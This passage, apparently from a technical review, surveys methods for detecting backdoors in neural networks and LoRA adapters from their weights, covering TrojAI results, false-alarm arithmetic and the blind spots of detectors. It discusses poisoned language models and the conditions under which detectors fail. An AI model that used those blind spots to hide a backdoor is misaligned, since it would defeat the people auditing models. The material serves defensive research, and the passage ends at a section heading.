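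Zheng and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rates because this is a repair method. Finding a channel above the threshold is weak evidence of a backdoor. If the values in a clean layer followed a bell curve, about one channel in 740 would exceed three standard deviations by chance, and a ResNet-18 has several thousand channels. It is also hard to choose u. A value of 3 to 4 worked on most of the architectures tested, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. The researchers could identify these values because they knew the triggers and could measure attack success, whereas a defender could measure only the loss of clean accuracy and would need some clean data to do so.

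### Probing the classifier's head

A defender can also test how the classes respond, rather than summarising the weights. For each class, *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) starts from several random patterns and searches for the input that maximises the margin between that class's score and the next highest. It then applies an outlier test to the margins, on the reasoning that a backdoor makes the target class's margin unusually large. It needs neither clean images nor reference models, and it makes no assumption about the trigger's shape. *FreeEagle* (2023) also works without data. It optimises artificial internal representations for each class and is designed to detect more complex backdoors.

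Both methods need repeated forward passes and gradient calculations for each class. In the 2026 retests, MM-BD caught 35–39% of backdoored models with a false-alarm rate of 19–21%, and *FreeEagle* caught 35–38% with a rate of about 12%. Wang and colleagues had reported that MM-BD outperformed earlier detectors on four datasets. The retests covered more architectures, and the researchers who ran them suggest that MM-BD was originally tested on too few.

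HTell, a detector by Yu, Yin and colleagues, avoids the search by feeding random vectors straight into the network's head, the final part that turns features into class scores. It then averages the probability that each class receives. This relies on the assumption that a backdoor enlarges the region of feature space that the model assigns to the target class, so random vectors land there unusually often.

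For a head with a single layer, this is closely related to the row sum. If every entry of the random vector is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the expected score of a class is half its row sum plus its offset, so a raised offset affects HTell's result but not the row sum. With the ten row sums above and offsets of zero, a vector that produced exactly the expected scores would give the last class a probability of about 27% and each of the others 7–9%. For networks whose features can be negative, HTell draws the entries from a bell curve centred on zero. The expected score then no longer depends on the row sum, but larger weights of either sign produce more extreme scores, so a class can stand out even if its positive and negative weights cancel. HTell found 69 of the 72 PreActResNet-18 models with patch triggers, while the row average found none.

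In its main test, HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. The models covered four image datasets, and most had 10% of their training data poisoned. In a smaller test on three sizes of ResNet, lowering the poison rate from 10% to 1% reduced the number of models detected from all 48 to 43, and the row average fell from 43 to 32. Neither paper tested the far lower rates that can be enough to backdoor a large language model.

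DFBScanner, by Yu, Fang and colleagues, looks for backdoors by examining only the model's last layer, without running any of the model. For each class, it computes up to 62 measures, including the average weight, the length of the class's row of weights, the offset, and the angle between that row and the others. It combines a selection of these into one score per class and compares the resulting profile with the average profile of clean models. In a test on 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, it caught 97.22% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4.19% of the clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model. The paper's headline false-alarm rate of 0.95% comes from a smaller test, in which it wrongly flagged two of 210 clean models.

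### How far "one model" really goes

Both 2026 detectors are "data-free" because they need no images, but they do need other models to choose their settings. HTell used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, and DFBScanner used 160 clean and 864 backdoored ones. The right threshold depends on the architecture and dataset, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that setting it for a new architecture can be difficult. Reese and colleagues note that the row-average test can also use a collection of models to improve its threshold. A detector calibrated on freshly trained networks may also misclassify copies that have been pruned or quantized (stored with fewer digits per weight), because these changes can alter the distribution of weights in ways that imitate or hide a backdoor.

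Factorisation methods depend on other models even more. In *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, Hossain and Oates (2022) compress each layer's weights to 2,000 numbers with a random projection, then split the weights of many models at once into a few underlying components. A separate classifier, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, uses these components to judge a new model. The method runs no images through the networks. It reached an AUC of 0.91 on 50 small digit classifiers after training on 400 others, and 0.89 on 144 object detectors after training on another 144.

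*Advancing Security in AI Systems* (2024) adds two more kinds of factorisation to the same pipeline. *TEN-GUARD* (Hossain and Oates, 2024) factorises activations instead of weights, which requires running the networks. These methods belong with the detectors trained on large collections of models.

| Method | What it compares | Other models needed | Forward passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
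| Fields and colleagues | Average weight of each class's row | None | None | 98% caught, 3.8% false alarms (polygon triggers); 58–64% and 11–16% in retests |
| Zheng and colleagues | Largest singular value of each filter | None | None | Attack success cut from 99% to 3%; no detection rate |
| Wang and colleagues | Widest winning margin of each class | None | Many, with gradients | 35–39% caught, 19–21% false alarms in retests |
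| HTell | Each class's response to random vectors | 570 for calibration | Through the head only, after a setup run | 99.0% caught, 2.1% false alarms |
| DFBScanner | Up to 62 measures of the last layer | 1,024 for calibration | None | 97.2% caught, 4.2% false alarms |
| Hossain and Oates | Components shared by many models' weights | 400 or 144 for training | None | AUC 0.91 and 0.89 |

The rates in the table come from different collections of models, so small differences between them mean little. Even HTell would wrongly flag about 21 of every thousand clean models in a model library.

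Unlike a single downloader, a model library can compare its models with each other, even if nobody knows which are clean. Yu and colleagues mixed a few backdoored models into groups of clean ones and used DFBScanner to flag those whose profiles least resembled the rest. They found 51 of the 54 backdoored models and flagged none of the 382 clean ones. This works only if most of the collection is clean and its models are comparable.

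### Several targets, or only one source

An outlier test detects a class that differs from the majority, so it can miss targets when there is more than one. If the ninth row sum in the example were 3.3 instead of 1.0, Dixon's Q would fall from 0.85 to 0.04 because the two largest values would be almost equal. The median test would still give both classes scores above 10. But if every class were a target and all ten sums rose by the same amount, neither test would flag any of them.

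This happens in an "all-to-all" backdoor, like the one that made Gu and colleagues' network classify each marked digit as the next one up. HTell's usual rule doesn't suit such models, so another version of it compares each model's whole response profile with an average from clean models. That version caught 693 of 700 all-to-all models, with 8 false alarms in 210 tests on clean ones. DFBScanner, which uses a similar comparison, caught all 120 it was tested on. Both methods need clean models for reference. Channel pruning doesn't, because it compares channels instead of classes. It cut the success rate of an all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10 from 93.9% to 1.1%.

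The last-layer signature may not reveal a trigger that works on only one source class. The argument for the signature depends on the target's row having to accept inputs of every kind, and Reese and colleagues likewise limit it to universal triggers. If the trigger causes only stop signs to be misclassified as speed limit signs, the "speed limit" row gains features from one extra class, and the excess could be too small to notice.

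The backdoor in Hossain and Oates's test had a single source class and a single target class, and made digit classifiers read a marked 0 as a 9. Every backdoored model had the same patch, source and target, so the detector may have learned only what that one backdoor does to the weights. Its AUC of 0.91 is therefore little evidence of how well it would detect an unfamiliar one. Wang and colleagues designed MM-BD to work with any number of source classes. Its results on the two 2026 benchmarks were weak, but neither benchmark lists a backdoor with a single source and a single target, so those results don't show how well it detects one.

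Clean-label poisoning similarly undermines the argument, because the target class's row gains no features from other classes. HTell's profile comparison detected 86 of 88 models poisoned this way but wrongly flagged 3 of 30 clean models.

### Two classes, and models of code

Outlier tests can't single out a class when a model has only two, because there is no majority for it to differ from. Dixon's Q always equals 1, since the gap between the two values is also their range, and the median test gives both classes the same score of 0.67. Even ten classes may be too few for some networks. DFBScanner caught about 98% of backdoored models on datasets with 43 and 200 classes, but 90% on CIFAR-10, which has ten, and only 66% for one small network on that dataset. The DFBScanner paper attributes this to the small number of classes combined with multi-layer heads, which dilute the change in the last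 layer.

Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the last-layer signature in language models with two output classes. They examined versions of nine pretrained models, including CodeBERT and several sizes of CodeT5, fine-tuned either to detect vulnerable programs or to judge whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The triggers were a harmless extra statement or a renamed variable, and 2–5% of the training examples were poisoned. An outlier test doesn't work with only two classes, so the researchers plotted the distribution of weights for each class and looked for a shift towards positive values in the target class. They found no shift in any of the 27 fully fine-tuned models, although the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time on all nine code-comparison models.

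They then kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only the classifier layer, so any backdoor had to be in the weights they were examining. Four models trained this way had attack success above 60% but still showed no major shift.

Hussain and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the backdoor over more weights, and that subtle triggers need only small changes. The first explanation can't account for the models in which only the classifier layer was trained. A more likely reason is that the original argument depends on features never being negative. Language models typically pass both positive and negative features to the last layer, and adding multiples of these to a row of weights need not raise the row's average. A test of row length or of responses to random vectors would work without that restriction on the features, but Hussain and colleagues did not try one.

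### Models without a class to single out

Many models don't sort inputs into classes. A language model that writes text has a last layer with one row for each token in its vocabulary, and a backdoor may not favour any single token, so an outlier test may have no single target row to find. For example, the trigger that switches Gaperon from English to French makes thousands of French tokens more likely, and a backdoor that issues a command produces a sequence of tokens that are all common elsewhere.

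Yu and colleagues made a first attempt to extend head probing to object detectors, which draw boxes around things in a picture, and to agents trained by reinforcement learning. For the detectors, they counted the valid boxes that random input produced. For the agents, they compared the scores of the possible actions. In both cases, the responses of backdoored and clean models differed visibly, but the researchers report no detection rates. For each new kind of model, someone would need to work out where to insert the random vectors and how to measure the response.

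## Can a classifier learn to tell poisoned weights from clean ones?

The row-average test starts from a theory of what a backdoor does to a network. A defender without such a theory can try to learn the difference from examples. The defender trains many clean models and many poisoned ones, turns each model into a list of numbers (its features), and fits an ordinary classifier that predicts "clean" or "poisoned" from the list. Each model is one training example, as each photograph was for the traffic-sign network. The method doesn't require identifying a target class, so it can also be used on models that have no classes, such as an agent that steers through a maze. But the classifier can learn only the differences present in its examples, and someone has to train all of those models.

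### Judging models by their answers

Some of the first detectors used the models' outputs as features. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 poisoned "shadow models" for each task. They chose the trigger, target label and poison rate at random for each poisoned model so that the classifier would not depend on one attack. They then ran every shadow model on the same ten inputs and gave the outputs to the classifier. They adjusted the inputs and the classifier together by gradient descent, which moved the inputs towards ones that clean and poisoned models handle differently.

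The detector's average AUC was above 0.97 on nine combinations of dataset and attack, covering images, speech, electricity readings and film reviews. The shadow models didn't have to be accurate. Those for CIFAR-10 classified only 39% of images correctly, against 61% for the models under test, because Xu and colleagues assumed a defender with only 2% of the training data. Including poisoned models in the detector's training mattered more. When the researchers trained it on clean models alone and flagged any model that looked different from them, the AUC ranged from almost 1.0 on one task to no better than guessing on two others.

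In *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2019), Kolouri, Saha and colleagues applied the same idea to image classifiers. They trained up to 2,000 networks for each dataset and architecture and put a backdoor in half of them. Each backdoor made the network assign triggered images from one source class to one target class, and the last-layer signature can miss backdoors of this kind. The triggers in the test networks never appeared in the training networks. The AUC for detecting backdoored networks was between 0.90 and 1.0 with ten tuned images, which they called litmus patterns, but below 0.6 on traffic signs with ten images of random noise.

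The AUC fell when the test networks had a different trigger size from the networks used for tuning. On traffic signs, five patterns tuned on networks with 7-by-7-pixel triggers reached an AUC of 0.83 on networks with 5-by-5 triggers, and patterns tuned on the smaller triggers reached 0.80 on the larger ones. When the sizes matched, five patterns reached at least 0.88.

Both methods need only a model's outputs, so a customer could use either without seeing the weights. A defender who has the weights can extract features from them directly, without knowing what a valid input looks like. The same program can then examine an image classifier, a language model or a malware detector.

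### TrojAI's hidden tests

Researchers who build both the models and the detector can easily fit one to the other accidentally. The TrojAI programme kept the two jobs separate. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the programme in 2020 to develop ways of checking a finished model for a backdoor before anyone relies on it. In 2022, it added a second phase that covered more kinds of model and the repair of poisoned ones.

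According to Reese and colleagues, the evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them poisoned, and organised them into rounds, each with its own type of task. The models ranged from malware classifiers with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In most rounds, the research teams received a labelled training set, built a detector and submitted it as a sealed software package. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran it on hidden test models, using a machine with no network connection. Another hidden set, the holdout, could show whether a team had fitted its detector to the test set through repeated submissions.

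The evaluators reduced the number of training models in later rounds, because a real defender is unlikely to have hundreds of labelled examples. They also trained some models from separate random starting weights and fine-tuned others from a public model. Reese and colleagues report that a common starting model makes weight analysis much easier, because a detector can examine what training changed.

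### Summary statistics for each layer

A simple way to turn a model into features is to summarise the weights in each layer. One TrojAI team, from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), used measures such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread and asymmetry of the weights, and the singular values. It computed these for whole layers and for individual channels, then passed them to a standard classifier, such as a random forest.

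No single obvious measure of the weights is enough to identify a poisoned model. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), Huster, Lin and colleagues tested whether poisoned models have larger weights, as might be expected because they must react strongly to a small trigger. They used ResNet image classifiers from TrojAI's round 11 and computed the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) for each table of weights. The average norms of clean and poisoned models overlapped so much that a threshold did no better than guessing. But a random forest that used the norm of every table separately judged 64% of unseen models correctly, so the norms contained some information about poisoning. Huster and colleagues had no good explanation for why.

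With its larger set of measures, the ICSI team reached an AUC of 0.99 in the first malware round and 0.95 in a round where language models answered questions about a text. Its AUC was 0.75 in an object-detection round and 0.72 in the third malware round.

TrojAI also scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always gave a 50% chance of poisoning would score 0.69. In the third malware round, the ICSI detector ranked the models better than chance but scored 0.97, so its probabilities were worse by this measure than a constant 50%. TrojAI originally judged teams mainly by cross-entropy, but switched to AUC after the teams had spent considerable effort adjusting their probabilities to avoid the penalty.

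The malware rounds suggest two reasons why results varied so much. Going by the dates of TrojAI's datasets, the models in the first round inspected PDF files and took up about 0.2 megabytes each, those in the second inspected Android apps and took up about 8 megabytes, and those in the third inspected network traffic and took up about 60 megabytes. The training set had 120 models in each of the first two rounds, where the AUC was 0.99, but only 48 in the third. Either the larger models or the smaller training set could explain the lower AUC in the third round, and these results don't show which.

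### A linear classifier on the weights themselves

Huster and colleagues dispensed with summaries and asked whether a flat boundary can separate clean from poisoned models when every weight is a feature. Their method has five steps:

1. Flatten each model by writing all its weights in one long list, in the same order for every model. This requires models of the same architecture. Any tensor (table of weights) whose size differs between models is left out, which can include the last layer.
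2. Divide each tensor by its standard deviation and, if all the models were fine-tuned from one original, subtract the original's weights.
3. Fit a separate classifier to each tensor, test it on models held back from the training set, and keep the 25 tensors that work best. Without this step, a huge table of word representations could crowd out a small but informative layer.
4. Within those tensors, score each weight by how far its own AUC is from 0.5, and keep the top 1,000. A linear classifier needs weights that tend to be higher in poisoned models or lower in them.
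5. Fit a logistic regression to the 1,000 weights.

The logistic regression gives the probability that a model is poisoned as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

where x is the list of selected weights, and w and b are the numbers that the detector learns. A penalty keeps w small, and cross-validation (repeated tests on models held out of training) sets its strength.

Subtracting the original model moves every list by the same amount, so subtraction alone can't change whether a flat boundary separates the two groups. It can help if done before dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose two weights in the original are 1.0 and 2.0. One fine-tuned copy has 1.1 and 2.3, and another has 1.2 and 2.6. The changes are (0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.6). Dividing each by its standard deviation, 0.1 and 0.2 respectively, gives (1, 3) for both. The classifier can then compare the direction in which fine-tuning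 moved the weights, regardless of distance.

Selecting 1,000 weights from millions is risky because some will separate the training models by luck. If 50 clean and 50 poisoned models each had 10 million weights that contained no information about poisoning, the AUC of a single weight would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the best 1,000 weights would all have an AUC above 0.72 or below 0.28. A classifier built on them could perform very well on its training models but no better than guessing on new ones. TrojAI's hidden models are therefore essential for judging this method.

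On those hidden models, the method reached an AUC of 0.99 in round 11, compared with 0.96 for the best rival. It used the same settings in every round, whereas rivals generally tailored their methods to each one. Reference subtraction raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 in the language round and from 0.90 to 0.96 in round 10.

| TrojAI round | Task | ICSI layer statistics (AUC) | Linear classifier (AUC) |
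|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – |

### Same function, different order

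Flattening a model's weights into a list assumes that a given position means the same thing in every model. This is roughly true for models fine-tuned from the same original model, but often false for models trained from separate random starts.

A classifier that compares the first weight of one model with the first weight of another may be comparing unrelated units, because a network's hidden units can be reordered without changing its output. Suppose a network has one input, three hidden units and one output. The weights into the hidden units are (0.2, −0.1, 0.9), and the weights from them to the output are (1, 4, 2). If we list the units in a different order, the incoming weights can become (0.9, 0.2, −0.1) and the outgoing weights (2, 1, 4). The output is a sum over the units, so it stays the same for every input, but the first number in the flattened list of weights changes from 0.2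 to 0.9. Three units can appear in 6 orders and ten units in more than 3.6 million, and the order that training produces depends on chance.

Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting the numbers in each tensor from smallest to largest. Both versions of the example then become (−0.1, 0.2, 0.9) and (1, 2, 4). Sorting keeps every value and gives each position a fixed meaning, since the last number is always the largest and the middle one is the median. If poisoning tends to produce one unusually large weight, the classifier can learn that.

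Sorting discards information about which weight belongs to which unit. If the outgoing weights were (1, 2, 4) instead of (1, 4, 2), the unit with the incoming weight of 0.9 would affect the output twice as much. The network would compute a different function, but the sorted lists would be the same.

The researchers tested sorting on two collections of models. One came from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition whose networks were trained from random starting weights and whose backdoors were designed to evade detection. The other was TrojAI's round 11, whose models shared pre-trained starting weights.

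| Models | Starting weights | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), small network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Random | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB), vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11, MobileNet | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11, ResNet | Pre-trained | 1.0 | 0.80 |
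| Round 11, vision transformer | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting the weights makes classification harder when models start from the same initial weights, because each weight's position is then informative. Suppose clean fine-tuning usually leaves a neuron's three incoming weights at (0.2, 0.9, −0.1) and poisoned fine-tuning leaves them at (0.9, 0.2, −0.1). The first weight is enough to tell the models apart, but sorting makes the two lists identical.

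The size of this loss is uncertain. In the same paper's leaderboard results for round 11, the AUC is 0.99 with or without sorting. In the language round, which also used pre-trained models, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81. The unsorted version also sometimes works on models trained from a random start. It separated the CIFAR-100 models perfectly and did well on TrojAI's reinforcement-learning agents. This may be because poisoning shifted many of a layer's weights in the same direction, so that almost any position would reveal it.

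Another TrojAI team, from SRI International, designed neural networks whose output can't depend on the order of the units. Unlike sorting, this can preserve some of the links between weights. In the first malware round, one of these networks reached an AUC of 0.80 from the raw weights, compared with 0.67 from histograms of the weights and their singular values. Both results were well below the ICSI team's 0.99, which came from statistics that also ignore the order of the units. Reese and colleagues also report that processing the raw weights of ten 1,000-by-1,000 matrices was too much for a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory, and a large language model has hundreds of bigger matrices.

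### Large models and small training sets

The ICSI team found that detection became less accurate as models grew, even when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same. A large model can spread a backdoor over many small changes, whereas a small one may need a few conspicuous changes. This fits Manoj and Blum's argument that a backdoor needs spare capacity. But larger models also give the detector more features to choose from, so it must be trained on more models to avoid learning coincidental patterns. Reese and colleagues treat the effect of size as plausible but not established.

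Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 training models. TrojAI's round 9 had 210, but these were split among nine combinations of language task and architecture, which left about 23 for each classifier. Many of the classifiers did poorly. The researchers then added models from the test set, which TrojAI had by then released, to the training data. On the holdout models, all nine classifiers then reached at least 0.6, averaging 0.77. On question answering, the hardest task, the method worked better on the simpler architectures than on RoBERTa. Huster and colleagues also attribute this difference to spare capacity.

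For large language models, even 50 examples are hard to obtain. TrojAI's April 2024 round on pretrained language models had 12 models for training and 12 for testing, averaging nearly 13 gigabytes each. To check a new architecture, a defender would first have to produce dozens of clean and poisoned versions of it. Someone who downloads one model is unlikely to do this, but a model library could do it once for a popular model and use the results to check many copies.

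### What the classifier may really have learned

A classifier uses whatever separates the poisoned models in its training set from the clean ones. This may be the backdoor or a trace of how the researchers made the poisoned models. For example, if they trained the poisoned models slightly longer than the clean ones, the classifier could score well by recognising signs of longer training.

The method can fail badly on unfamiliar models. In round 13, the linear classifier's AUC was 0.52, and none of the seven versions that Huster and colleagues tried exceeded 0.56. The small training set can't be the whole explanation, because the language round also had about 40 training models for each architecture, and the AUC there was 0.97. Huster and colleagues point out that the hidden models in round 13 came from a different distribution and had different triggers. The only entry to exceed 0.8 used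 a form of trigger inversion. The ICSI team reached 0.75, which suggests that the weights still contained some usable information that the linear classifier missed.

A new trigger doesn't always defeat the classifier. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks from scratch on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Some of the poisoned networks had a checkerboard trigger and the rest had a faint watermark. Detectors trained on one trigger and tested on the other reached AUCs of 0.83 to 1.0 with sorting and 0.45 to 0.63 without it. The networks had the same training data and the same two architectures, so the trigger was the main thing that changed.

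TrojAI's evaluators ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. Not all of these detectors were based on weights. One team's detector worked well in round 3 but poorly in rounds 2 and 4, and another team's worked well in round 4 but poorly in the two earlier rounds. A third team's later detectors still worked well on older models, so a detector can become more general when its designers have seen more kinds of model.

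Three of that third team's early submissions to round 4 clearly overfitted, doing very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and met the round's target. In the cases the evaluators examined, teams did not do much better on the test set than on the holdout. They had overfitted to the models they could see, but there was no sign that they had exploited repeated submissions.

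In a sensitivity analysis, many detectors still worked when the architecture or source dataset changed, but they were extremely sensitive to the models' learning rate, number of training epochs and accuracy, and to noise and the properties of the trigger. This is worrying because a defender doesn't know what learning rate an attacker used. Reese and colleagues conclude that the teams put much of their effort into tuning detectors for a particular round, which limited how well the early ones worked elsewhere. The linear classifier is even more limited, because its list of features doesn't fit a model with different tensors.

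Work outside TrojAI has similar weaknesses. Yu and colleagues criticise trained detectors for relying on known attacks and for being tested on fixed combinations of dataset, architecture and backdoor. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) tests a classifier on unseen adapters, but the poisoned ones come from the same two families of attack and the same range of poison rates as those used to calibrate it. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that more than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a harder set of photographs in a thousand classes. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that results on the simple datasets did not carry over to realistic ones.

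### What a flag is worth

Even when the classifier correctly flags a model as poisoned, the owner has little to act on. The classifier produces a probability but doesn't identify the trigger or the target behaviour, so the owner can't demonstrate the backdoor to the supplier, judge how dangerous it is, or write the triggered examples needed to unlearn it. Other ways of reading weights may provide more. For instance, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic that requires no collection of poisoned models and picks out a word fragment from the trigger.

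If backdoors are rare, most flags will also be false alarms, as in the earlier example of a thousand models. To calculate how many, let π be the share of models that are poisoned, d the share of poisoned models that the detector catches, and a the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is

dπ / (dπ + a(1 − π))

Suppose 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned, and a detector flags every poisoned model but also 5% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag the poisoned one and about 50 clean ones, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct. In a TrojAI round, where about half the models are poisoned, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

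The probabilities a classifier outputs need the same correction. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of clean and poisoned models, a well-calibrated output of 95% means that the evidence favours poisoning by 19 to 1. When only 1 model in 1,000 is poisoned, the odds before the test are 1 to 999. The evidence raises them to 19 to 999, a probability of about 1.9%.

When poisoned models are this rare, a detector that catches every one of them can wrongly flag only about 0.1% of clean models if half of its flags are to be correct. Yu and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 0.95% and 4.19% for DFBScanner. At those rates, only about 9% and 2% of its flags, respectively, would be correct.

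Confirming a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1% would also require testing about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. A detector that flags none of n clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. TrojAI's round 11 had 216 test models. If half were clean, a perfect result would have shown only that the false-alarm rate was probably below 2.8%.

A weight classifier is more useful as a first filter. In the example, it reduces 1,000 models to 51 without losing the poisoned one, leaving few enough for the defender to run a slower test on each. Reese and colleagues suggest following weight analysis with trigger inversion for this reason. If the second test also caught every poisoned model and flagged 5% of clean ones, and its errors were independent of the first test's, the poisoned model and two or three clean ones would remain. Independence is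 a strong assumption, though, because a clean model with a natural backdoor could set off both tests.

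## Does a fine-tuning update reveal more than the whole model?

Many published models are fine-tuned copies of a well-known original. A defender who has the original can subtract its weights from the copy's, one matrix at a time:

ΔW = W_copy − W_original

The difference ΔW contains only what fine-tuning changed, so a backdoor planted during fine-tuning makes up a much larger share of ΔW than of the full matrix. Suppose a weight matrix in the original model has a largest singular value of 50, and the backdoor adds a rank-one change of strength 2. That change can't move any singular value by more than 2, so the largest stays between 48 and 52, which looks unremarkable. But if the harmless part of the fine-tuning has no direction stronger than 0.5, the backdoor is about four times as strong as anything else in ΔW. Subtraction helped in TrojAI's language round for a similar reason.

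### Adapters

Someone who downloads a LoRA adapter already has the difference. The base model stays as it was, and for each matrix that the adapter modifies, its file holds two thin matrices whose product is the change:

ΔW = BA

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 adapter represents the update to that matrix as the product of two smaller matrices, B (4,096 × 16) and A (16 × 4,096), which have 131,072 entries in total. The product has at most 16 non-zero singular values. Harmless and backdoored adapters are both low-rank, so a detector has to measure how evenly the update is spread across its 16 directions.

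It also has to examine the product of the two thin matrices, because many different pairs give the same product. For example, doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A changes both matrices but has no effect on the model.

To measure concentration, square each singular value and divide by the sum of the squares. This gives each direction's share p of the update's "energy". The *spectral entropy* is then

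H = −Σ p ln p

It is highest when all directions have equal shares and zero when one direction has everything.

| Singular values | Share of the strongest direction | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% | 1.39 |
| 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 86% | 0.53 |

Some researchers use the singular values without squaring them. The second row's share then becomes 60% and its entropy 1.09, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. With either definition, doubling the whole update leaves the share and the entropy unchanged, because they depend only on the relative sizes of the singular values. The Frobenius norm measures the update's overall size.

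### Why one rule might give one direction

When a matrix W receives an input v, a gradient step changes W by a multiple of g vᵀ. Here g is a column of numbers that says how the output should move, and vᵀ is the input written as a row. This product always has rank one. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, point out that if every step uses the same input, the total change still has rank one, however many steps there are. For example, with v = (1, 0) and two steps with g = (2, 1) and g = (1, 1), the changes add up to

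[2 0; 1 0] + [1 0; 1 0] = [3 0; 2 0]

which acts only along the first input direction. A third step with the input (0, 1) would add a second direction.

A trigger hardly varies across poisoned examples, and these examples usually have the same target response, so the weight changes they produce should largely align. The alignment is only approximate in a real model because the words around the trigger affect v and the earlier layers change during training.

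The same argument applies to harmless rules. The changes also add up to a rank-one update if the inputs vary but g always points the same way. An adapter that sorts film reviews into "positive" and "negative" comes close to this, since every example pushes the output along the line between two words. An adapter that opens every reply with a company's greeting would also produce a concentrated update. High concentration is therefore evidence of narrow training, and a detector has to separate poisoned adapters from harmless ones trained just as narrowly.

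### Twenty numbers per adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) tested how well such measurements work in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, an updated version of *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*. They looked at the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in one late layer, the 21st. For each matrix they computed the five measurements below, using unsquared singular values. The last, kurtosis, is high when a few entries of the update are far larger than the rest. They then used logistic regression to turn the 20 numbers into a probability that the adapter was poisoned.

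The poisoned adapters were trained on data that was 1%, 3% or 5% poisoned, and they made the model print a version of the word "HACKED" after a rare token or a short, ordinary phrase. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the researchers trained and calibrated the detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 of each. The detector made no errors in the final test for any of the three models.

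No single measurement did as well. The table gives each one's AUC on the calibration adapters, averaged over the four matrices.

| Measurement | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Share of the strongest direction | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

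Concentration helps distinguish poisoned adapters from clean ones, but an AUC of 0.83 means that it ranks about one in six pairs of a poisoned and a clean adapter incorrectly. A measurement also counts as useful in these figures whether poisoned adapters score higher or lower on it, because the direction can differ between models.

The size of the update was the weakest clue here, but in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, simple norm statistics separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The results probably differ because of the choice of clean adapters. If the clean adapters differ from the poisoned ones in little except the poison, a 2% difference in size can be enough to tell them apart. In a mixed collection, size also depends on the task and the length of training.

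Even with no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 6%. The adapters were also more uniform than those in a public library, since all of them had rank 16. The researchers checked other settings with a score from 0 to 1 that combined several measures of how far apart clean and poisoned adapters were. Rank made little difference to the score, which was 0.61 at rank 8 and 0.75 at rank 32. The layer made more difference, with scores of 0.79 at layer 21, 0.27 at layer 3 and 0.07 at layer 9, so a detector that uses the wrong layer could miss a backdoor.

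### No common signature across model families

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each base model, so their perfect scores show that the method works in three model families, but not that a detector trained on one family works on another. They compared the families in a separate analysis of 2,104 adapters. They averaged each of the five measurements over all of an adapter's matrices, then compared the resulting lists by cosine similarity. This compared the relative sizes of the measurements and did not produce an accuracy score.

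Two adapters for the same base model had an average similarity of 0.32, and two for different base models had −0.15. The base model therefore affected the measurements more than the poison did. Within each family, poisoning shifted the average consistently, and across families, two poisoned or two clean adapters were more alike than a mixed pair. Poisoned adapters from all three families did not cluster in a single region, so a defender would need new labelled adapters, clean and poisoned, for every new base model.

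### Reading the payload

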